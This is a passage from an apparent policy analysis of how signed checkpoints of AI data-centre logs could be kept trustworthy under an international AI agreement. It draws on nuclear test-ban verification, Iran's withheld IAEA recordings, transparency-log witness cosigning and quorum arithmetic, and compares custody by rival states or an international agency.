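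In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, published in 1988, Simmons claimed that the chain gave a complete technical solution after nearly two decades of work:

- Nobody has to keep any part of the data secret from any participant at any time.
- Only all the parties together can make a forgery that nobody can detect.
- No party acting alone can weaken the others' confidence that the data are authentic.
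- Third parties can be logically certain of the data's authenticity.

The claims about forgery and proof apply well to AI logs. If the laboratory, State B and the agency each sign every checkpoint with their own equipment, none of them can forge one alone, and the laboratory cannot disown one by leaking its key. The claim about secrecy does not apply, because a laboratory's records are full of trade secrets, whereas a seismic reading reveals little that the host minds sharing. The parties would therefore have to sign hashes of material that most of them cannot read.

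Later work on the test ban also favored public keys. In *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, Draelos recommended them for regimes with many members, along with authentication at every critical station. For on-site inspections, Mukhortova proposed using faster shared-key codes for bulk data and keeping signatures for critical evidence. This choice hardly arises for an AI log, because one signature on a Merkle root covers every entry beneath it.

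### Whether the sensor itself is sound

Simmons assumed that the data acquisition system was sound and that any cheating would consist of altering, forging or replaying its data. But a chain of trustworthy devices will still authenticate false data from a rigged seismometer. Tolk (2015), in *Authentication in Arms Control*, treats confidence in the equipment and confidence in the data as related but separate matters, and Simmons solved only the problem of confidence in the data.

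Later work on nuclear inspections suggests the assumption is weak. Kouzes and Fuller (2001), in *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*, studied radiation detectors for a Russian store meant to hold up to 50 tons of plutonium from dismantled weapons. They worried most about hidden switches, which make a detector give a false result only when someone triggers them. Ordinary testing can show that a detector is broken or badly designed, but not that it contains a switch nobody has triggered. They recommended simple components, full documentation, and comparing the installed software with a copy rebuilt from the source code. They thought random selection was perhaps the most powerful tool.

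MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, explain why measurement equipment has to be selected at random. The host wants to be the last to handle the equipment, to make sure it leaks no secrets, and the monitor wants to be the last, to make sure it gives accurate results, but they cannot both be last. MacArthur and colleagues propose that the two sides design the equipment together and that the host approve several identical copies. The monitor then randomly picks one copy to use and at least one more to take home and examine. The spares are stored under joint seal.

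Suppose State A supplies ten signing devices for the laboratory's log, and State B picks one for use and takes another apart. State A has the best chance of getting a rigged device into use undetected if it rigs five. That chance is 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28%, but State B has a 50% chance of catching it. If State B dismantles three devices, State A does best by rigging two, and its chance of success falls to about 13%. These figures assume that State B always recognises a rigged device when it takes one apart.

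In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, Cankaya cites a demonstration in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the distribution of impurities in its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. He writes that arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have failed. Research on the problem continues, and Berkeley Lab's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Arms Control Monitoring and Safeguards Projects* lists papers from December 2025 and January 2026 on how to detect tampering in radiation sensors.

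Whatever writes the entries in an AI log plays the role of the seismometer. If the laboratory's own software writes them, Simmons's assumption fails. The network taps that Cankaya and colleagues propose are a better candidate. Simmons's rule is that each party need trust only its own contribution, and the taps' optical splitters extend that rule to the sensor itself. Inspectors would still have to make sure that no cable bypasses the taps.

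### Iran's recordings, February to September 2021

Simmons's claims are about whether data are authentic. They do not cover a host that stops the data or withholds them, as Iran did in 2021.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, had monitored Iran's compliance with the 2015 nuclear deal since January 2016. Its equipment included online enrichment monitors and electronic seals, whose recordings it could collect automatically. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) recounts that Iran announced it would end the deal's additional monitoring on 23 February, under a new law. On 11 February the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that the agency might later be unable to recover the knowledge it needed to resume its role.

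On 21 February the two sides reached a temporary understanding that let the IAEA continue its essential monitoring for up to three months. Iran would also keep to its ordinary safeguards agreement, which covers declared nuclear material. The details were in a confidential technical annex, but Iran's atomic energy organisation explained the main condition publicly. According to the Arms Control Association, the organisation said it would keep recording and would give the IAEA the data if Iran got sanctions relief, but would erase the recordings if sanctions were not fully lifted within three months. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Grossi confirmed the agreement on erasure. He called the arrangement a stopgap to avoid "flying completely blind", and hoped the recordings could later be used to reconstruct what had happened.

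Iran did not carry out the threat when the three months ended. A second IAEA report, dated 24 May, records an agreement to store the existing data and keep the equipment running until 24 June. On 25 June, the IAEA reported that Iran had not answered Grossi's letter asking what would happen next. The same day, Iran's ambassador in Vienna said that keeping the recordings had been a "political decision" and that the IAEA was not "entitled" to them, according to The Iran Primer.

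World Nuclear News' *Iran agrees to continued surveillance of nuclear sites* (2021) reported that a new agreement on 12 September allowed inspectors to service the equipment and replace the cameras' storage media. But the footage would stay under seal in Iran until the parties agreed to restore the nuclear deal, according to The Iran Primer's *Iran, Nuclear Watchdog Reach Deal on Monitoring*. The February agreement had contained the same limit, and almost seven months later the IAEA still had no access to the recordings.

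The loss of knowledge is harder to measure. Global Issues' *IAEA strikes deal with Iran on monitoring of nuclear programme* (2021) quotes Grossi as saying that the IAEA's confidence in its continuity of knowledge had been declining and had recently "significantly further declined", but he did not list missing items. Iran had suspended measures covering uranium ore concentrate and the manufacture of centrifuge parts as well as enrichment, so the gaps were likely to be in those areas. When inspectors return, they can weigh declared uranium, but they cannot easily count centrifuge parts that were made in their absence and have since left the workshop.

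The joint statement does not mention giving the IAEA hashes of the recordings. If the cameras had sent out a hash of each day's footage, the IAEA could later have shown whether Iran had substituted other footage, but the hashes could not have restored footage that Iran had erased. The proposed AI logs have the same weakness because the plaintext stays in the data centre. State A could seal it or threaten to erase it during an unrelated dispute, and State B's checkpoints would not help. State A could also refuse to let anyone replace full drives or broken taps.

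Keeping a second, encrypted copy of the records in another country would reduce State A's leverage, and the drives would cost little compared with the data centre. State A would worry that State B might one day break the encryption, and would probably prefer a jointly sealed store on its own soil. But Iran's recordings were also under seal, and although a seal shows that someone has opened a store, it does not stop a government from destroying the contents.

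### Four arrangements compared

The table below shows arrangements for custody of the checkpoints. None of them protects the records, and the laboratory writes the log in every case. Under "operator alone", the laboratory also holds the only key and all the checkpoints. Under "agency", the laboratory signs the checkpoints, and the agency holds the only outside copies and decides which are valid. Under "rival states", the laboratory signs, but a checkpoint counts only when a quorum of states has countersigned it, and each state keeps a copy. Under "split key", the laboratory, State B, the agency and others each hold a share of one key and keep a copy of the checkpoints. A set number of them must act together to sign.

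If the signing key is split between the laboratory and other parties, those parties might be able to forge a checkpoint, that is, make a valid one without the laboratory's consent. The laboratory could use that possibility as an excuse to disown a genuine checkpoint. Requiring the laboratory's share for every signature would prevent both. It would also let the laboratory block new checkpoints, but the laboratory can already do that in practice by not sending records to the log.

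| Who can... | Operator alone | Agency | Rival states | Split key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| forge a checkpoint? | Someone who steals the key | Someone who steals the key, if the agency accepts the result | Someone who steals the key, with the help of a quorum of states | Enough shareholders acting together, unless the laboratory's share is compulsory |
| fork the log? | The laboratory, at will | The laboratory, with the agency's help | The laboratory, if enough states sign both histories, or if the quorum is so small that separate groups can approve one each | Enough shareholders who sign both histories, or separate groups that each have enough shares |
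| withhold a checkpoint? | The laboratory | The laboratory or the agency | The laboratory, until it sends the checkpoint out; after that, only all the states that hold it, acting together | Only all the shareholders that hold it, acting together |
| block a new checkpoint? | The laboratory | The laboratory or the agency | The laboratory, or enough states to prevent a quorum | The laboratory, by sending no entries, or enough shareholders, by refusing to sign |
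| disown a checkpoint later? | The laboratory, because nobody else has a copy | The laboratory, by claiming that someone stole its key, with only the agency's records to contradict it | The laboratory, by claiming that someone stole its key, against the records of every state that countersigned | The laboratory, by saying that the others signed without it; if its share is compulsory, only by claiming that someone stole the share |

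## Rival states as witnesses who countersign checkpoints

Countersigning is meant to stop a fork before readers accept different histories, whereas comparing checkpoints reveals it only afterwards. State B, the agency and other parties would each run a witness, a small server with its own signing key. The laboratory would send every new checkpoint to all the witnesses and attach the cosignatures they return. Readers would ignore any checkpoint with fewer cosignatures than the required number, called the quorum.

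If States A and B are rivals, State B has no reason to help a laboratory in State A keep two conflicting versions of its log, so its witness will refuse to sign checkpoints from the second version. But State B may well have reasons to stop signing altogether, perhaps because of an unrelated dispute, and if the quorum depends on its signature, the log will stop too.

### How a witness decides whether to sign

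The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* sets out the exchange between a log and a witness. It comes from C2SP, a community project that publishes specifications for cryptographic software. In the running example, the laboratory's log held four entries at nine o'clock and eight at ten. State B's witness has already cosigned the nine o'clock checkpoint, so it has stored the number 4 and hash 1-4. At ten o'clock the laboratory sends it the old size (4), a consistency proof (hash 5-8) and the new checkpoint. The witness then does the following:

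1. It checks the laboratory's signature against the public key it holds for this log.
2. It checks that the old size matches the last checkpoint it cosigned. If not, it refuses and replies with the size it has on record, so that the laboratory can send the right proof.
3. It uses the proof to check that the new tree extends the old one. If both trees have the same size, their roots must be identical.
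4. It stores the new checkpoint.
5. It returns a cosignature that includes the time.

If the laboratory later offers this witness a checkpoint from the other history, with a different entry 6, the witness refuses it, because at eight entries the root differs from the one it stored, and at any larger size no valid proof exists. The companion specification *tlog checkpoint* forbids a log from signing inconsistent checkpoints, but only the witnesses can enforce that rule against a dishonest operator.

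The protocol requires the witness to check and store each checkpoint in one indivisible step. Suppose the laboratory sent both ten o'clock checkpoints to State B's witness at the same time. Badly written software might check both against the nine o'clock record before storing either, find both valid, and cosign both. A witness restored from an old backup could make a similar mistake, because the backup would lack its latest cosignatures. An honest state can therefore sign two histories by accident, and the quorum has to allow for such accidents as well as for dishonesty.

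A witness that has never seen a log accepts the first checkpoint without proof. To address this, the parties could have every witness cosign the empty log on the day it opens. A state that joins later could start from a checkpoint that a quorum of witnesses has already cosigned.

Running a witness takes few resources. The witness needs no access to the data centre, receives only hashes and sizes, and has to store only the latest checkpoint of each log, although State B would want to keep every checkpoint as evidence. C2SP recommends the signature algorithm ML-DSA-44, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Its signatures take up 2,420 bytes, against 64 for the older Ed25519, but ten states signing every hour would still produce only about 210 megabytes of cosignatures a year.

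### The narrow meaning of a cosignature

According to C2SP's *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, a witness that cosigns a checkpoint attests that, as of a given time, the largest consistent tree it had seen for that log had the root shown in the checkpoint. The witness does not attest to any extra lines that the operator adds to the checkpoint. If the laboratory used such a line to report how many chips were running, even ten cosignatures would not be evidence that the figure was correct.

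A cosignature also does not assert that the entries are true. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* gives the example of a log of firmware, the built-in software of devices, whose witness cannot tell whether the firmware is legitimate and leaves that to auditors who know the field. State B's witness would cosign eight false entries as readily as eight true ones, and it would not detect that a ninth was missing. The agreement should state these limits, because State A could otherwise present a year of State B's cosignatures as State B's approval.

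Sigsum is a project that runs public logs of signed software. On its mailing list, Möller describes a cosignature as evidence that the log has published an item in a way that is hard to "un-publish". This is only partly true of an AI log, because the laboratory can still refuse to show the records beneath the root.

*Transparency Log Cosignatures* allows witnesses to make additional statements when they sign, such as that they have copied the whole log up to that point, if readers know in advance which statements a key stands for. Whoever stores the 200 petabytes of hashes from the network taps could use a separate key to make that statement. The other parties would then know that a full set of hashes existed outside the laboratory.

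### Experiments and present use

Syta, Tamas and colleagues proposed witness cosigning in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) for bodies such as certificate authorities, whose signatures much of the internet relies on. A spy who steals such a body's key can use it against a single victim without anyone else noticing. If the victim's software also requires cosignatures, the spy must either steal many witnesses' keys too or show the forgery to honest witnesses.

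Their system, CoSi, arranges the witnesses in a tree with the authority at the top. Each witness picks a secret random number, derives a value from it, combines that value with any from the witnesses below, and passes the result up the tree. The authority computes a challenge from the final combined value and the statement to be signed, and sends it down. Each witness uses its private key to answer, and the combined answers form one signature. If nearly all the witnesses take part, the signature is under 100 bytes. It also records which witnesses were absent, so readers can apply their own rules about whose signatures they need.

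With 8,192 witnesses, a round took slightly over two seconds on average. The witnesses were programs sharing at most 32 machines, with an artificial delay of 200 milliseconds for each round trip. Syta and colleagues also added cosigning to Google's certificate log software, which took 315 lines of code and less than a week of one person's work.

An international agreement would not need a system on this scale. In the same experiments, collecting separate signatures was simpler and faster for small groups and became impractical only beyond about 256 witnesses, more than the number of states in the world.

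Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues (2020), in *Think Global, Act Local*, simulated groups closer to the size of a treaty's membership. In their design, the log sends each checkpoint to every witness, the witnesses never communicate with each other, and readers collect the signatures themselves. With 25 witnesses that were online 99% of the time, three of which could be dishonest, a checkpoint reached its quorum of 15 in about half a second. When the witnesses were online only 90% of the time and six could be dishonest, reaching a quorum of 16 took about three seconds because the log had to repeat its requests. The simulation ran on one workstation and delayed every message by 100 milliseconds, which accounted for almost all the time. Checking a proof took about six microseconds and signing took about 90. Speed should therefore not be an obstacle for hourly checkpoints.

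Sigsum built cosigning into its logs to avoid needing gossip. In an early version of its design, witnesses fetch the latest checkpoint at least once a minute and sign it only if it is less than five minutes old. Software publishers wait up to ten minutes for a cosigned checkpoint, which their users can then check offline.

Several organisations also run witnesses that any suitable log can ask to use, though these services are still fairly new. Google lists witnesses for development and staging (the last stage of testing before full use) and says its production witness is still being prepared. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that the service has "decent odds of encountering bugs". The people who run these witnesses want the logs to work, which may not be true of rival governments.

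### How many states must sign

Honest witnesses can unknowingly help a dishonest laboratory. Syta and colleagues point out that an authority can have one group of honest witnesses cosign one history and a separate group cosign another. Each group signs because the history it sees is consistent. The quorum therefore has to be so large that two separate groups cannot both reach it.

Suppose there are *n* witnesses, a checkpoint needs *k* cosignatures, and *f* of the witnesses collude with the laboratory. The colluders will sign both histories, which gives the laboratory 2*f* cosignatures. The other *n* − *f* witnesses will each sign only one history. Across the two histories, the laboratory can therefore collect at most 2*f* + (*n* − *f*) = *n* + *f* cosignatures. A fork needs *k* for each history, or 2*k* in all, so it is impossible if

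*k* > (*n* + *f*)/2

The same *f* witnesses could instead refuse to sign anything. The log then has only *n* − *f* witnesses left, and it keeps running only if

*k* ≤ *n* − *f*

A quorum that meets both conditions exists only if (*n* + *f*)/2 is less than *n* − *f*, which simplifies to

*n* > 3*f*

Any group of witnesses that might collude against the log must make up less than a third of the total. Many blockchains depend on the same limit. Meiklejohn and colleagues prove an equivalent rule for *n* witnesses, of whom *f* collude. They add that if *n* is only 3*f* + 1, every honest witness has to be online all the time. To keep running with *d* honest witnesses also offline, the log needs *n* > 3*f* + 2*d*.

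When there are few witnesses, one dishonest witness can be enough to fork the log. *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) shows a test policy that requires cosignatures from two of three witnesses, a number chosen for reliability. The log keeps running if one witness goes offline, but a dishonest witness can sign two conflicting histories. If the other two witnesses each sign a different one, both histories have the required two cosignatures.

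### Two blocs and one neutral state

Suppose seven states run witnesses for the laboratory's log: State A and two allies, State B and two allies, and one neutral state. If each bloc acts as one, *f* is 3, and the rule calls for at least ten witnesses. With seven, every quorum leaves a weakness:

| Quorum out of seven | Witnesses that must sign both histories for a fork | Refusals that stop the log |
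|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 |

With a quorum of five, State A's bloc can help the laboratory fork the log. The laboratory shows one history to two of the other four states and a different history to the remaining two. State A and its allies sign both, so each history gets five cosignatures. Either bloc can also stop the log, because only four witnesses are left if three refuse to sign. A quorum of six rules out a fork by one bloc, but then any two witnesses can stop the log by refusing to sign.

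Adding enough neutral states to outnumber either bloc would solve the problem. With two blocs of *b* states each and *m* neutral states, *n* is 2*b* + *m*, so the condition *n* > 3*b* becomes *m* > *b*. Two blocs of three therefore need four neutral states, which makes ten witnesses with a quorum of seven. Forking the log would then require four states to sign both versions, and stopping it would require four to refuse, so neither bloc could do either alone.

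A failed attempt would also leave evidence. If State A's bloc signed both histories and the laboratory split the other seven states four to three, one history would get seven cosignatures and the other six. The three states that signed only the second history would hold a checkpoint, signed by the laboratory, that conflicts with the accepted one.

Under this arrangement, a fork becomes possible if even one neutral state secretly joins State A's bloc, and the log stops if one neutral server fails while either bloc is refusing to sign. Tolerating one such server failure takes six neutral states and a quorum of eight out of twelve. Blocs of unequal size also require more neutral states. If the larger has five members and the smaller two, the rule calls for nine. It may be hard to find that many states that both sides accept as neutral, and a bloc could put pressure on the weakest of them.

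The parties could use fewer witnesses if they gave up protection against a boycott by a whole bloc. If *s* states might sign twice while *r* others fail to sign, the same reasoning gives *n* > *s* + 2*r*. With seven witnesses and a quorum of six, the log can withstand three states that sign twice and one that is offline. The parties would then have to resolve a boycott through diplomacy. Accepting that risk is probably the better choice, because everyone notices at once when a log stops, while a fork can stay hidden for months.

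Another option, suggested by Syta and colleagues, is to divide witnesses into geopolitical regions, each with its own threshold. A developer with the username haydentherapper has proposed similar two-level quorums for Sigstore, a system for signing software. Suppose a checkpoint needed signatures from two of the three states in each bloc. Any two pairs from a group of three share a member, so a fork would need at least one state in each bloc to sign both versions. State B would not have to rely on any neutral state. The log would keep running with one witness offline in each bloc, but two refusals within the same bloc would stop it.

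### A state that relies on its own witness

State B could also ignore the quorum and accept only checkpoints that its own witness has cosigned. Meiklejohn and colleagues let readers set such rules, and give the example that Google's Chrome might require a quorum to include a witness run by Google. Under its own rule, State B would reject a rewritten history even if the other nine states all cosigned it, and no other state could interrupt State B's record by refusing to sign.

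The rule alone does not expose a fork. If the laboratory shows State B a false entry 6 from the start, State B's witness will cosign that history, and State B will have to compare checkpoints with another reader to detect the fork.

State B can close most of this gap by also requiring a cosignature from a party that it trusts and other readers rely on, such as the agency. Two readers cannot end up with different histories if both require a cosignature from the same honest witness. The quorum rule has the same effect because it ensures that any two quorums share at least one honest witness.

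The own-witness rule is less useful to third parties. Suppose State B brings a tribunal a checkpoint signed by the laboratory and by State B's witness. The tribunal can verify that the laboratory's key signed it, but must rely on State B's word for when it arrived and cannot tell whether other readers received the same one. With cosignatures from seven of the ten states in the larger example, even someone who had never dealt with the log before could check both points.

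The same checkpoint can satisfy both State B's rule and the tribunal's, because C2SP cosignatures are separate lines under the checkpoint and readers ignore lines from keys they do not know. If a boycott breaks the quorum, State B can continue under its own rule while the tribunal waits. Sigsum logs can likewise accept cosignatures from many witnesses, and users decide which witnesses matter to them. In CoSi, however, the authority selects its own witnesses, and State B could hardly leave that choice to a laboratory in State A.

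### Refusing to sign as a political weapon

The effect of a boycott depends on what the agreement requires when a checkpoint lacks a quorum. If the data centre must stop work, State B's bloc can shut down a rival's laboratory by switching off a few servers. If work may continue, State A's bloc can suspend the monitoring the same way.

Syta and colleagues discuss a commercial version of this problem, in which witnesses to a manufacturer's software updates demand money for their signatures. They propose requiring many cosignatures for automatic updates but letting owners install an update by hand with few or none. Witnesses who know the manufacturer can bypass them in this way have little to gain from extortion. This remedy would work badly for an AI log, because State A's allies could refuse to sign to trigger the lower quorum, and then sign two different histories under it. It is safer for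 each state to fall back on its own witness, since this does not lower anyone's requirements.

An agreement could also require states to sign and explain their refusals. Under the C2SP protocol, a witness refuses with an unsigned web error code, so State B could later deny having sent it, and the laboratory could invent one. A signed refusal would contain the rejected checkpoint, the last checkpoint the witness had cosigned, the proof it had received and the reason. Most of the technical reasons, such as an invalid signature, a failed proof or a different root at the same size, would come from the C2SP checks. Anyone could repeat the check, and if the checkpoint turned out to be valid, State B would have signed a false reason. The laboratory would have to sign its whole request, because otherwise State B could attach a bad proof of its own making.

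A state might prefer not to respond and to blame the network. When a CoSi witness seems to be missing, the authority can try to contact it directly or ask other witnesses to try. The agency and the neutral states could do the same for the laboratory by passing its request to State B and recording whether State B's server accepted it. After several attempts by different routes, State B could no longer plausibly blame the network.

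States also need a way to protest without stopping the log. Syta and colleagues suggest that witnesses could give two signatures, one confirming that they have seen a statement and another confirming that they have validated it. The agreement could require State B to cosign every consistent checkpoint, but let it withhold the second signature if it believed the entries were false. State B could then object in public without damaging the record it may later need as evidence. None of this would stop a government that wanted to wreck the agreement, but it would make that intention harder to hide.

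### Counting states instead of signatures

The quorum rule requires independent witnesses, but software can count signatures without checking that they come from different witnesses. GitLab's *CVE-2026-49834* (2026) describes a similar flaw from July 2026 in sigstore-go, a library that programs use to check signatures on software. (A CVE number identifies a publicly reported security flaw.) Users could require evidence from two or more logs to protect against one compromised log. But the library counted the entries it had verified, or the routes by which it had verified a certificate, without checking that they came from different logs. One compromised log could therefore meet the requirement alone by forging several entries. Version 1.2.0 fixed the flaw, which had a severity score of 5.9 out of 10.

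That flaw concerned logs, but the same mistake would be easy to make with witnesses and would defeat a quorum. The C2SP protocol includes a sample reply in which a single witness returns three cosignatures, two under one name and one under another. Software that counted signature lines would count this witness as three. The risk would be greatest while states were switching to a new signature algorithm, when each might sign with both its old key and its new one.

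Even correct software can identify only which witnesses are registered separately, not which share an owner or operator. The first production policy built into Sigsum's tools names three witnesses, run by Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis. Rudberg acknowledges that their shared parent company is a weakness. Transparency.dev reports that custodians have installed 15 witness devices called ArmoredWitnesses, but describes the Google team that operates them as the one "reputational unit" behind the network. Counting the 15 devices as one witness would be safer under the quorum rule than counting them as 15.

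State A could exploit a loose definition of a witness by registering its academy of sciences, its standards institute and a friendly company as three witnesses. Syta and colleagues warn that a witness group cannot be open to everyone, because an attacker could fill it with fakes. At a minimum, each state should have one vote, however many keys it registers. The agreement should also say who may hold a witness's key, who may give that person orders, and who may supply and host the server. Otherwise, an ally of State A might let State A's contractors run its witness. And if all ten states bought the same software, one bug in how it stored checkpoints could lead all ten to cosign both histories.

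Political dependence is harder to define in a treaty. Alliances change, and no government would sign a text that listed it as another state's follower. Negotiators can avoid naming blocs by setting a quorum high enough to protect against the largest group they think could act together.

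## An international agency as keeper of the checkpoints

If the parties cannot find enough neutral states to act as witnesses, they could ask an international agency to keep the checkpoints. The best working precedent is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna, which gathers signed data from monitoring stations on its members' territory and searches the data for signs of nuclear explosions.

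CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 187 signatories to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and 293 certified monitoring stations. The treaty is not yet in force because some of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. The CTBTO will not formally exist until they do, and for now a Preparatory Commission does its work under the same name.

### One frame of data, from Nevada to Vienna

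Stations send their readings in individually signed blocks of data called frames. The United States hosts station PS47, which measures ground movements at Mina, Nevada. According to Sandia's *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014), a security token at each station generates the private key and the matching public key, so nobody has to carry a private key to the site. Local operators run the procedure. CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations* announced a three-day course in April 2026 to teach nominated operators to generate keys and to request and install certificates.

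A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given station. To get one, the operator uploads the key through a portal run by the CTBTO's permanent staff, the Secretariat, and a certificate authority issues the certificate. The data centre in Vienna and the members' national data centres can then fetch it from a shared directory, along with a list of revoked certificates.

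The signed frame travels to Vienna, sometimes through the host state. Herrington, Rembold and colleagues report in *Certification of U. S. International Monitoring System Stations* that when Sandia helped prepare PS47 for certification around 2000, it received the station's data through the American national data centre. A host that forwards frames can delay or drop them, but it cannot alter them undetected.

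The data centre in Vienna and the national centres each check the signature on the monitoring data. If the check fails, the Vienna centre does not use the data to detect explosions. An AI agreement would need a stricter rule, because a laboratory could spoil its own signature to keep a damaging checkpoint out of the record. The agency should keep the faulty checkpoint and treat the valid one as missing.

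Computers in Vienna combine the readings and send members lists of possible events after one, four and six hours. Analysts then review them and issue a bulletin within two days. CTBTO's *International Data Centre* explains that the member states own the data and have full access to the raw readings, and that they, not the Secretariat, decide whether anyone has broken the treaty.

The private key is on the host state's soil and local operators control it, so the signature alone cannot rule out false readings. Sandia describes two further safeguards. The equipment sits in a locked vault or building with an intrusion switch, whose status is monitored from Vienna. Analysts also compare each station's signals with those from the rest of the network. An explosion shakes the ground in several countries, so a station that recorded nothing would stand out. AI logs lack this second safeguard, since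 a training run in State A produces no signal that a data centre in another country could detect. The nearest substitute is to rerun some of the logged computations.

### The security reviews of 1996

Sandia reviewed the security of the network while governments were still negotiating the treaty. *Comprehensive test ban treaty international monitoring system security threats and proposed security* (February 1996) found no clear consensus on the security requirements and no clear statement of the threats. It identified four threats to the system as a whole and proposed using them to guide the design.

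In August 1996, *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* reported that the parties still had to agree on whom the system should guard against and whom it could trust. It also called the Vienna centre a "potential single point of failure". It recommended that national centres back up Vienna's archive and be able to route data in Vienna's place, that no one be able to issue a bulletin alone, and that several parties share the trust in key management.

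The CTBTO's system addresses much of this problem. Stations sign their data and verify the signatures on commands they receive. National centres check the same signatures as Vienna and can analyse the raw readings themselves. A dishonest analyst in Vienna could still issue a false bulletin, but any state with the data and the expertise could show that it was wrong.

Vienna remains the hub, however. The CTBTO distributes data to its members from there and says it keeps a complete archive there, going back more than two decades. National centres can keep the data they receive, but they provide a full backup only if some of them choose to keep everything. If the CTBTO dropped a frame, members might mistake the loss for an ordinary fault, since its list of causes of failed transmissions includes rodents chewing through cables.

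The advice on keys led to further work at Sandia. Craft's *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System* proposed a public-key system that used methods from industry to distribute trust, and Herrington's *Data surety demonstrations* summarised trials of key management and signing hardware. In the system Sandia described in 2014, each station makes its own key, so nobody holds them all. But every public key goes through the Secretariat's portal to the certificate authority. Anyone who controlled that authority could certify a false key for PS47 and sign invented frames with it. Requiring several parties to approve each certificate would make this harder.

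An agency for AI logs would face the same danger if it certified the laboratories' keys. State B should get the laboratory's public key directly from the laboratory when the agreement begins and compare it with the key the agency has on file.

### What AI proposals give to a central body

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full treaty text. The treaty would create a Coalition Technical Body with a director-general, under an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China.

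Within 120 days, each party would have to give the technical body a register of every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, with locations and, where available, serial numbers. Parties would update the register at least every 90 days. They would also report any training run of more than 10²² operations before it began and let the body's staff examine the code and data under supervision. At declared data centres, the body could use inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, operators' declarations of their workloads, and reruns of those workloads. Signed logs are not on this list, but the list is open-ended, and a log would help to stop an operator from changing a declaration later.

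The body would have to pass everything it received or generated, unfiltered, to the United States and China. The other parties would have no right to this full access, although the Council could share sensitive information with those it chose to consult. Scher and colleagues expect both powers to insist on verifying compliance for themselves, which full access would help them do.

As at the CTBTO, the body that collects the data would not decide who had broken the agreement. It could gather documents and recommend remedies, but the Council would rule on violations. The Council needs consensus for any active decision, so a member accused of cheating could presumably block a ruling against itself. The draft explicitly requires consensus for a challenge inspection, so the member could certainly block that. If State A sat on such a Council, State B could not count on an official finding against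 the laboratory and would need evidence it could use on its own.

Other proposals are less detailed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a permanent secretariat for the international AI summits, replacing the one each host government now provides. It would carry work over from one summit to the next and check whether companies were keeping their safety commitments. Scher, in his later catalogue of verification mechanisms, argues that inspection bodies would probably have to be international, because national ones might be too lenient with their own side and foreign ones might overreach. The same argument applies to the body that keeps the checkpoints.

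### The case for an agency, and how it could fail

An agency gives the parties someone to hold responsible. If ten states keep their own checkpoints and some go missing, no state has to explain the loss to the others. An agency has a director whom the parties can question. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, they can also recall the director. International civil servants run the CTBTO's Secretariat, and a plenary of all signatories sits above it, according to *Governing the Atom Brief 7 CTBTO* (2024) from VCDNP, a Vienna think tank on disarmament. One working group prepares the plenary's decisions on budgets and administration, and another prepares its decisions on verification.

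But the states that supervise the agency are also the ones it monitors. A large enough bloc could install a friendly director in a plenary that decides by vote. Either member of a two-member Council that decides by consensus could block any appointment, and the draft also lets each member veto the technical body's decisions. State A could use these powers to keep the agency quiet about the laboratory, but not to change a checkpoint that State B already holds. Capture of the agency therefore does the most damage when the agency has the only outside copy.

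Infiltration is harder to prevent, because an international agency has to hire from its member states. The CTBTO recruits as widely across the world as it can, which helps its legitimacy but would give any intelligence service a lawful way in. Under the tap design by Cankaya and colleagues, the operator keeps the plaintext and the session keys that can decrypt recorded traffic, so a spy who could only read the agency's checkpoints would learn very little. A spy who could delete checkpoints or use the agency's signing key would be more dangerous. The 1996 advice to have two people issue each bulletin would help here, preferably with the two from rival states. The technical body in the draft would also hold a map of the world's AI chips, which is a much better target for spies and a good reason to keep the checkpoints on separate machines with separate staff.

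The second argument for an agency is continuity. Governments change and may leave the agreement, whereas the CTBTO's Secretariat has operated since March 1997 even though its treaty has never entered into force. The obvious weakness is funding. In late 2025 the CTBTO's members adopted a budget for 2026 and 2027 with no nominal growth, and its executive secretary described voluntary contributions as "increasingly critical". The organisation has put off replacing major equipment, and its *Annual Report 2025* warns that running equipment past its useful life is not viable. Under the treaty text in Nuke Watch's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*, a member two years behind with its contributions loses its vote, but this does not replace the missing money.

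The draft AI agreement would leave its agency more exposed to financial pressure, because only Council members would pay for the regular budget. If the United States and China paid equal shares, either could halve the agency's income by withholding its share. Since the Council adopts the budget by consensus, either could also block it.

Checkpoints are so small, however, that the agency should be able to keep storing them after almost any budget cut. Even with a post-quantum signature, hourly checkpoints from one data centre take up about 22 megabytes a year. A thousand data centres would produce 22 gigabytes a year, less than the CTBTO's network carries in an average day. A shortage of money would first affect inspectors and the maintenance of network taps. The archive would remain intact, but the log entries its checkpoints cover would become less trustworthy.

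The third argument is that an agency could help small states. Many could not analyse seismic data alone, so the CTBTO trains their staff and gives them a software package called "NDC in a box". In 2025 it helped to set up two new national data centres (NDCs). An agency for AI logs could provide similar software for checking signatures and consistency proofs, but a small state can already do those checks on an ordinary computer. It would find it harder to judge whether the laboratory's records described permitted work, because that takes AI experts and access to secrets.

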